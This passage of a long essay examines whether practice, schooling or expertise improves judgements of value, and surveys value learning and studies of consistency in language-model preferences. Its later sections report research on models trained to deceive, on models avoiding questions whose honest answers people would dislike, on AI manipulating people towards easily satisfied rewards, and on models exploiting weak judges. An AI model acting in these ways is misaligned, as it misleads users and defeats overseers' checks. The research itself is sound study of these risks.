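Both groups had the same chance to learn about the goods, but only the forced traders had to make swaps they would normally have avoided. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that traders discover "their preferences regarding trade itself" and not their preferences among goods. This would also explain why people learn so slowly in a free market. Those who are nervous about trading avoid the trades that would reassure them, just as the shoppers in Delaney and colleagues' experiment never corrected their low opinion of fruits they had not tried.

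The experiment was small, and the difference between the two kinds of practice fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The forced traders may also have thought the experimenter wanted them to swap. Engelmann and Hollard accept this, but point out that pleasing the experimenter has nothing to do with how much someone wants a DVD.

The swap rate is also a weak measure of how well people choose. A rate near 50% shows that people's choices no longer depend on which object they were given, but people who tossed a coin would also swap half the time. A grant officer who inherited programme A might keep funding it because she finds ending grants awkward. Practice at ending grants could end this habit without teaching her anything about whether A is better than C.

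### Schooling

The best evidence that education makes people more consistent comes from Malawi. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and three colleagues (2018), in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, studied a programme that offered randomly chosen secondary-school girls a year of financial support. The support reduced absence and dropping out, and raised scores on a qualifying exam. Four years later, the researchers gave the participants a series of economic choices and scored how consistent these were with maximising some utility function. Those offered support scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for changes in cognitive and other skills.

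The offer was made at random, so the result does not simply reflect a tendency for consistent girls to stay in school. But the programme provided money as well as encouraging attendance, so we can't be sure that the lessons caused the result.

*Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce, 2019) found no effect of an extra year of school on the quality of people's decisions in England. The government raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and the researchers gave 25 risky choices to about 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cut-off date. The change in the law had improved people's qualifications and incomes. The participants were in late middle age, so any effect on their decisions may have faded, or an extra year of school may matter less where everyone already has ten years of it.

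Neither study measured whether schooling gave people better priorities.

### Selection

List's dealers chose their work. People who hate parting with their possessions make poor dealers and are likely to quit, so the remaining dealers could look rational even if they had learned nothing from the market. List did find that the endowment effect shrank but did not disappear when people took part in four trading sessions a week apart, which suggests some learning. In Engelmann and Hollard's free-trade groups, however, three of the ten people who had traded most swapped at the end, and so did three of the ten who had never traded. These samples are too small to settle the question, but they show no sign that voluntary practice helped.

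Selection also complicates the comparisons among academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on a test of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Studying philosophy may have taught them to distrust first impressions, or the field may attract people who already do. Selection could also hide an effect of training. If people with unusually changeable intuitions are drawn to ethics because the cases puzzle them, training might make their intuitions much steadier, but still no steadier than anyone else's.

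Members of a profession can share values because people with those values are more likely to join, even if the profession changes no one's mind. Suppose half of all students prefer programme A to programme C, and the other half prefer C. If those who prefer C are twice as likely to become education economists, two-thirds of education economists will prefer C. A foundation that consulted them might attribute this majority to their training, even though they held the same views before it began.

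### Who counts as an expert on value

To find out whether experts judge value better than other people, a researcher first has to decide who the experts are. In chess she can identify them by their results. For the grant officer's choice, she might pick health economists if she thinks the best programme is the one that adds the most years of healthy life. If she thinks nobody should lose help because of old age, she might prefer people who have spent years caring for the elderly. The two groups may well rank A and C differently, in which case her choice of experts is also a choice between their rankings.

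Grading people by their agreement with experts has the same problem. If health economists write the answer key, a student who has learned to think like them will get high marks, but a critic who rejects their way of counting benefits will say the student has got worse. The critic and the economists could agree about every fact and about how the student answered every question, and still disagree about whether the marks measure improvement.

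Expertise can be defined without mentioning right answers. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a moral expert could be someone "familiar with moral concepts and with moral arguments" who has plenty of time to gather information and think. A researcher can check whether someone meets this description without taking sides on A and C. But we still wouldn't know whether such people judge value any better, and McGrath's puzzle about deferring to moral experts arises again.

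*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of philosophers around the world, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though most thought so. These results are evidence of how philosophers see their profession, and people can be confident in training that doesn't work. Philosophers' claim to analytic skill is more credible because other people can check it, for instance by testing whether philosophers spot invalid arguments.

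### Where training can help

The officer could benefit from an ethicist's help even if she has no reason to adopt the ethicist's values. A specialist may know that some of the four hundred children would have gone to school without programme C, or that the patients in programme A need further treatment to survive. These are matters of fact, so the officer can ask for evidence.

An ethicist can also draw distinctions that the officer has missed. The officer may think she favours the children because they are young, when she actually cares about how many years they would benefit. The ethicist could test this by asking her to choose between a young patient who has one year to live and an old patient who has twenty. Rini cites several philosophers who think their training sharpens such skills, including noticing ambiguity and seeing which details of a case are relevant. The experiments on order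 and framing do not show otherwise, because a person can be good at separating two questions and still give answers that change with how the questions are ordered or worded.

Or the ethicist may raise something the officer has neglected, such as what the patients' deaths would mean for the grandchildren they look after. If the officer already cares about children who lose a carer, she can see for herself that she left something out. If she doesn't, the ethicist can give her arguments, but cannot point to past cases in which people who gave the grandchildren more weight turned out to be right.

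## Inferring an agent's values from its choices

A foundation that wanted a machine to award its grants would have to specify how much life, sight and schooling matter. Nobody can write those weights down with much confidence, so some AI researchers hope machines can infer what people value by observing them, an approach called value learning. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine takes a record of someone's choices and searches for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function assigns a score to each possible outcome or action.

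*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) contrasts this aim with imitation. A machine that copies the grant officer can at best award grants as well as she does. One that inferred what she was trying to achieve could do better, but it would also have to identify which of her choices were mistakes.

### The usual model of mistakes

Most methods assume that people usually choose what they value more, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the standard error model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two options, this gives

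P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(C)))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, she chooses A half the time if the two are equally good, 73% of the time if A is better by 1 unit, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

Inverse reinforcement learning does this calculation in reverse. If the officer chooses A over C 73 times out of 100 and β is 1, the machine infers that A is worth about 1 unit more to her. The data would fit just as well if the difference were 2 and β were 0.5, which is harmless because she still prefers A. But the data would also fit if β were −1 and A were worth 1 unit *less*, in which case she values C more but tends to choose what she values less. The usual method rules this out by assuming that β is positive.

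The model also assumes that errors are random. Suppose the officer chooses A over B 73 times out of 100, and chooses B over C and C over A just as often. The best-fitting utilities are then all equal, so the model represents her as having no preferences, though she has three clear ones. Or suppose she always funds programme B because she thinks it restores sight to five hundred people, when it restores sight to only fifty. A machine that doesn't account for her false belief will overestimate how much she values sight, and seeing her repeat the mistake will only increase its confidence in that estimate.

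### One record of behaviour, opposite values

A natural remedy is to infer a person's mistakes along with their values. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot separate the two using behaviour alone, even if it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

1. Describe the person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her skills and biases.
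2. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) equals her actual behaviour.
3. Any reward function fits, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always produces her behaviour.
4. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. So −p(−R) = p(R), and if p and R fit her, −p and −R fit her too.

The grant officer's choices fit opposite values, unlike in the earlier example, where the official with opposite values made the opposite choices. These are some of the explanations that would each predict the grant officer's behaviour perfectly.

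| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | She follows a script that ignores her wants |
| To do exactly what she does, since each of her actions scores 1 and any other scores 0 | She takes the action with the highest score |
| To avoid doing what she does, since each of her actions scores −1 and any other scores 0 | She takes the action with the lowest score |
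| To help people live, see and learn | Fairly well, with some biases |
| To stop people living, seeing and learning | Badly, in exactly the way that helps them |

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the officer's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three explanations in the table add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as simple as possible. The last differs from the fourth by little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants to help people or harm them.

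Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The point about opposite values does not depend on this conjecture. Simplicity depends on the programming language, so we could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but we would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

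The machine has no safe course of action either. Every reward function fits the officer's behaviour, and whatever the machine does on her behalf, there is one under which it loses at least half as much as it could.

People nevertheless infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation could establish them. Sharing them explains why people agree about one another, but doesn't show whether their inferences are correct.

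### What further assumptions can add

Some researchers assume that people's planning is close to the standard model of human error, then adjust the model to fit their behaviour. This favours explanations in which people are fairly competent. Others use tasks whose rewards are known, much as experimenters induce a value by promising to buy back a card for $2. A machine could learn how people err in those tasks, then look for the same errors elsewhere. But it would have to assume that people make the same errors when choosing between life and schooling as when pricing a card.

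Looking inside the decision-maker may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and be judging by his confidence. These opposite goals both explain the call. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and not Bob's manner, we could tell that she wanted to win. But we would need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, which is much harder than reading labels in a program.

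Background knowledge about beliefs and values can also narrow the possibilities. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Suppose we start out 2% confident that he wants anchovies and 98% confident that he wants tuna, and think that someone who wants tuna picks up anchovies 5% of the time. The probability that he wants anchovies is then

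0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

If we had started at 50%, it would be 95%. The same choice therefore looks like a probable mistake or a clear preference, depending on what we assumed beforehand.

De Font-Reaulx also proposes inferring values from other values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes a vaccine will help, she probably values being vaccinated. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her, apart from any value it has in itself. This method could predict what people want in situations they have never faced. For instance, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. It helps less with the officer's choice between A and C, because she may value the things she is weighing for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine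 should do for someone who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes it is harmless.

In the comments on Shah's article, a reader suggested first asking people how they want to live while they figure out their values, then learning the rest of their values from the lives they choose. Shah replied that this assumes people answer that question correctly. The reader admitted that his own answer was almost certainly mistaken.

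Shah acknowledged that he was assuming people have a true utility function, which some deny because people's choices often conflict. To avoid that objection, he proposed using a utility function that encodes the best actions for the best possible universe instead. Another commenter found this just as obscure, because he had not explained what makes a universe best. Shah agreed that his definition relied on a value judgement. A machine could therefore find this function only if it already had a standard for ranking universes.

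### Narens and Skyrms on agreeing about trade-offs

The methods above are meant to find values that people already have. Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, describe a process that could lead people to agree on how to compare one person's gains with another's, even if there were no right answer to find. They write about people rather than machines.

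Adam and Eve have to decide who washes the dishes, and each is willing to do it if the other would mind more. They cannot work out who would mind more from their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary. So each estimates a trade-off rate, which is the difference between Eve's best and worst outcomes divided by the difference between Adam's best and worst outcomes.

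Suppose that washing up would make Adam worse off by 25% of the distance between his best and worst outcomes, and Eve worse off by 10% of the distance between hers. Adam puts the rate at 1, so he thinks Eve's loss equals 10% on his scale and she should wash up. Eve puts the rate at 4, so she thinks her loss equals 40% on his scale and he should do it.

They talk, and each moves towards the other's rate. In one of Narens and Skyrms's examples, Adam closes one-eighth of the gap in each round and Eve closes two-eighths. The remaining gap is then five-eighths of the previous one, so it shrinks from 3 to less than 0.03 in ten rounds. Adam covers a third of the original distance in total, and they settle on

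1 + (1/3) × 3 = 2.

Eve's loss now counts as 20% on Adam's scale, less than his 25%, so she washes up. If Adam had closed two-eighths of the gap each time and Eve one-eighth, they would have settled on 3, her loss would have counted as 30%, and Adam would have washed up. In both cases, the person who closes more of the gap each time does the dishes.

Narens and Skyrms prove that the rates converge under much weaker conditions. Each gap must depend continuously on the one before it, and must be smaller unless the previous gap was zero. A shrinking gap has to approach some limit, and another round would leave a gap of that size unchanged, so the limit must be zero. The proof assumes good will, since people who move away from each other's rates to gain an advantage may never agree.

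Narens and Skyrms count a comparison of two people's utilities as successful if the two agree on it. They say there are infinitely many possible agreements, and that people may mistake the one they reach for an objective fact. Adding a third person can expose the mistake. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them to Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them to Susanne's. Eve's utilities should then be multiplied by 4 to convert them to Susanne's. If Eve and Susanne separately settled on 3, the three agreements cannot all be objectively right. If they had settled on 4, that would show only that the agreements were consistent.

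The theorem does not rule out a right rate. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people would agree on trade-offs at some deeper level because they are fundamentally alike. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) examines a biological version of this idea and argues that belonging to the same species is not enough to make people's utilities comparable. Even if no rate is correct, agreement can still be valuable because it lets Adam and Eve cooperate. Agreement is less reassuring when the harms fall on someone else. Two grant officers could use the same process to agree on how to weigh schooling against saving lives, without the children or the patients taking part.

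### Pettigrew on choosing for changing selves

A person's own values may also change between making a choice and living with it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that she should then choose on behalf of her past, present and future selves. She uses her current beliefs about the world, but replaces her current utilities with a weighted average:

U = w₁ × (past utility) + w₂ × (present utility) + w₃ × (future utility),

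where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to save 10% or 15% of her income for retirement.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Weights of 25%, 25% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.33 | 7.25 |

With equal weights she should save 10%, but if her future self gets half the total weight, she should save 15%, even though none of the three selves has changed its mind. The example also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for all of them. If we doubled every number on her future self's scale, she should save 15% even with equal weights. So the woman has to solve Adam and Eve's problem before she can apply the rule, and she cannot negotiate with her future self, who does not exist yet.

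Pettigrew suggests that past selves may deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self, and that future selves may deserve more if they will share many of the agent's current memories and beliefs or have values close to her current ones.

The last consideration matters for Aneri, who is choosing between jobs in conservation and the police. By her past and present values, police work scores 2 and conservation scores 6. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. If she joins the police, however, she will come to value conformity, and her future self will give police work a score of 18. If that self has weight w, joining the police is worth

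2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 if w is greater than 1/4. With equal weights she should join. If she gives her future self less than a quarter of the weight because its values are so different from hers, she should not.

Pettigrew discounts distant values because people could otherwise make their lives go better too easily, by learning to like whatever they get. In one of his examples, someone can either fight oppression or come to approve of it, and giving their different selves equal weight can favour approval. He calls this intolerable and considers giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, but then somebody has to decide which values are impermissible.

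A machine that can influence the people it learns from raises a similar problem. If manipulative adverts lead people to buy a product, their behaviour could mean either that they now want the product or that the adverts have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising expected reward may gain by pushing people towards behaviour that suits an easily satisfied reward function, even if it assigns a low probability to that function being theirs.

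People's later approval of an influence would not show that it was good for them. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. On his account, stability is therefore not enough, since a future self could have stable values and still deserve little weight.

Pettigrew tests his weights mostly by asking whether they give acceptable answers in particular cases. For example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that he will later want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks he should commit, and counts it in favour of his account that Fernando's future self gets less weight as its values become more extreme. But if that weight only halves each time the future self's preference for keeping the money becomes four times as strong, its influence on the decision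 doubles, and a strong enough preference will still outweigh his present self. Pettigrew could choose a steeper discount to avoid this, but he would be adjusting the rule to fit his judgement about Fernando, much as in reflective equilibrium.

### Demski on learning when any feedback may be wrong

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, does not treat any single source of information about values as fully reliable. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) compares learning how one should behave to learning a language. Children hear sentences with mistakes, teachers sometimes correct them wrongly, and grammar books state rules that have exceptions. Most children still learn to speak well, and some eventually speak better than their teachers.

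Demski wants a machine that can learn from feedback in this way and also revise its view of what the feedback means. It might discover that a supervisor's ratings are less reliable just before lunch. To do so, it needs some way of judging ratings, which may also be wrong. We could let the machine learn how to judge them, but then we would have to specify how it should learn that. Each added level of learning seems to help, but it requires a new specification that could be mistaken.

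His tentative solution uses quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of a set of options rather than always taking the one with the highest score. Suppose we trust a certain way of generating grant proposals, in that only one in 10,000 would be disastrous. If a machine picks at random from the top 5% by some score, the risk of disaster is at most

0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002,

or one in 500, even if the score happens to favour disasters. Always taking the top-scoring proposal would offer no such protection.

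The score, the trusted set of options and the percentage could all be wrong too, so Demski has other quantilizers choose them, and still others choose the settings for those. He looks for a stable point, where adding another layer would make no difference, but warns that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points". Harmful programs in an early layer could also choose harmless-looking successors that contain subtle faults, then disappear from the later layers. In a follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), he corrects parts of the model and doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point.

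Demski therefore needs a better measure of success than stability. In the discussion below *Learning Normativity*, he agrees with a commenter that the aim is to design a mechanism that we cannot expect to improve on, rather than to get norms "correct". If we could say what a better mechanism would do differently, we could tell the machine, and it would take this into account. This standard is stricter than stability because a machine stuck at a crazy fixed point would fail it as soon as someone could explain what was wrong with the machine.

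Such a machine could still share any mistake that nobody was able to point out. The comparison with language makes this seem less serious than it is, because a new use of a word largely becomes correct once all English speakers adopt it. Most of us would say that accepting slavery would be a terrible mistake even if everyone did it, but then nobody would be left to tell the machine so.

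## Consistency in the preferences of language models

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can cheaply give a model thousands of choices, so it is easier to test for consistency than a person. They usually use "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

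### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a list of about 500 outcomes. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders.

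They then fitted a utility function that allows for changeable answers. Each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers x about 84% of the time.

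Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

Some of those values were alarming. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers also retrained a small model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. On open-ended questions, the retrained model gave the answer with the highest fitted utility 30% of the time, compared with 37% before. So training can change what a model values while largely preserving its tendency to choose what it values most.

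### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows much. They reasoned that if a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should still prefer it when the outcome improves. They used outcomes from the earlier list to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They compared every version with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one alternative. A curve passes if this win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

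Suppose a ladder describes an eye operation, from version 1, after which patients can only tell light from dark, to version 7, which gives them perfect sight. The alternative is a year of school for four hundred children. Two models choose the operation this many times out of 20:

| Version of the operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (passes) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
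| Second model (fails) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second model fails because it chooses version 5 less often than version 4. If it prefers version 5 to version 4 in a direct comparison, its majority choices form a cycle: version 5 over version 4, version 4 over schooling, and schooling over version 5. The ladder test is stricter than a search for cycles, because a model would also fail it if its count dropped from 14 to 13, even though it would favour the operation both times and there would be no cycle.

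When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, but only about 60% of their curves passed. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, where a model works through the question in writing before answering. They also counted the curves with a statistically clear trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
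|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Pass rates did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger standard version, both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning raised pass rates considerably for all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered them for GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

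With reasoning, clear trends became rarer in all six models, as the last two columns show. A flat curve also passes, so a model that always chooses schooling, whichever version of the operation it sees, gets a perfect score. This is sensible if schooling is far better than any version, but a model that ignored the improvements to the operation would do the same. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, the fewest clear trends and notably flat average curves. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer answers rather than closer attention to how good the outcomes are.

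The ladders also depend on a judgement about value, because a model can pass only if it shares the ladder-writers' view of what is better. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the versions. Of the 146 original ladders, 100 were kept, and 29 of those concern American politics. The official who wants people to go blind would fail on the eye operation, because he would choose it less often as it improved. But a difference in values does little to excuse the models' failures, since they nearly always agreed with the ladder-writers' view when asked directly.

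Models did worst on ladders about personal freedom and religion and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the moral disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but it rests on only three ladders about freedom, one about religion and four about life and species.

### Choices that models have to carry out

In both of these studies, the models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67), much as Mazeika and colleagues had found.

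Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For tasks from people's jobs it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same habit as expressing indifference and count it as a tie. Whether consistency grows with capability therefore depends partly on how researchers count ties and on whether they look for cycles or use ladders.

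Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, a preference that developers are unlikely to want. At the average effect size, a model would choose a question without this feature over one with it about 86% of the time, other things being equal.

A model's preferences can also be stable in one setting and different in another. When Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors or put long software logs before the questions, the models' rankings changed little. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which it is deployed. An observer has to decide which choices belong to the same record when judging consistency, as with the students who compared jobs in one task and named salaries in another.

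A consistent ranking may also have little influence on how well a model performs a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told models that success at a task would bring about an outcome the models had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake did not rate the work higher when the model had ranked the outcome high. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

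### Training on a model's own consistency

Developers often want to train models on questions for which they have no reliable answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used consistency as a substitute for those answers. They took a model trained only to predict text and had it label claims as true or false.

1. Give eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim and have the model predict its label from the existing ones.
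3. Resolve any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score, and occasionally even if it does not, so that the search does not get stuck.

The score rises when the model can predict each label from the others and falls with each contradiction. After many rounds, the researchers trained the model on the labels it had produced and compared its accuracy with that of models trained on labels from other sources.

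| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Guessing which of two authors is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |

These results are impressive, and the second row suggests that the method does not simply favour popular beliefs. The last task comes closest to a value judgement, but its "right" answer was the majority vote of four people.

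Freedom from contradiction cannot explain this success. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labelling the claims that favour honesty and correct code true and the other two false involves no contradiction, but neither does the opposite labelling. The method picks the first because the model, trained on a great deal of human writing, assigns it a higher probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a theory along these lines, in which the original model supplies the prior, meaning the starting assumptions about which sets of answers are plausible.

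The method can therefore reward whichever idea is already most prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and its labels matched the person's choices no better than chance. A model trained only on the books of a society that took slavery for granted would be a more worrying case. Labels marking slavery as acceptable might be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

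### Training on expert ratings

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate arguments instead of conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that a particular objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments, with ratings from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for features such as clarity and strength.

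One of the arguments is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, presumably because the premise only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave at least 0.95 to another critique, according to which the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too.

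*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a follow-up in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict these ratings. They scored it on pairs of critiques of the same argument. If the expert rated one critique 0.9 and the other 0.2, the model's loss was 0 for ranking them in that order and 0.7 for reversing them. On one set of critiques kept out of training, its average loss fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after short training and 0.053 after longer training. Random ratings had a loss of 0.173 in Cooper and colleagues' tests.

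Much of the improvement came from weak critiques written by AI. On one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none that high. The trained model might have learned to recognise the style of AI writing, but it kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded. Rewording does not remove every irrelevant cue, however. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by rewarding length. They also expect a model trained to score well with such a judge to exploit its weaknesses.

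A judge without these weaknesses would still reproduce the raters' opinions. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater rated 211. If she undervalues some kind of argument, a judge trained on her ratings will probably undervalue it too. Even perfect ratings of the objections to programmes A and C would not settle how the grant officer should weigh lives against schooling.

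### Training on mutual prediction

Another approach rewards answers that help predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this in slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, although the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while those who say three are unlikely to expect anyone to say four. We could therefore work out who knows more without being able to solve the problem ourselves.

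For training, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a separate model, which they call the expert. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the second participant earns

score = log(probability after / probability before).

If her answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, she scores log 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, she scores −0.69.

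They tested the method on 37,079 questions and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model to deceive, then retrained it to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert was about sixty times smaller. In a separate test, models that judged answers directly did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Mutual prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

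Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts have the same prior expectations, honesty is a best response when everyone else is honest. With a large and varied enough group, this holds approximately even if their expectations differ. The proofs do not cover participants who collude.

Values raise a further problem, because people's answers can predict one another for reasons that have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose that 90% of people in one town prefer programme A to programme C, and 90% in another prefer C. The expert does not know which town the participants come from, so it starts at 50%. After one person says "A", it gives the next person a

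0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

chance of saying the same. In the first town, someone who says "A" will score 0.34 on average and someone who says "C" will score −0.87. In the second town, these scores are reversed. The method rewards people for agreeing with their neighbours, even if the towns differ only in how they bring up their children.

Qiu and colleagues also ask what we can learn about moral progress from differences in how well past and future people can predict each other. Such a difference may not be enough to show progress. A former racist may understand his old friends better than they understand him, which suggests he has learned something, but a man who has joined a cult may have the same advantage over his old friends.

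### From known answers to values

Wen and colleagues had written the answer key for the poems, so they knew that their method had failed on them. Without the key, they might have had no reason to distrust the labels. Success on maths problems is a reason to trust any of these methods on values only if the method works for the same reasons on both. Similarly, testing Galileo's telescope on objects on Earth was a reason to trust what it showed of the moon only if it worked the same way for both.

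Some evidence suggests that skills learned in one domain do not always carry over to another. Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning made little difference to how well models rated critiques. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess was that developers train reasoning mainly on maths and coding, and that the benefits do not extend to philosophical arguments. Newer models may differ, since *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's loss from 0.065 to 0.050. But these figures measure agreement with human raters, so if reasoning led a model to rate a critique correctly where the raters had not, its loss would rise.
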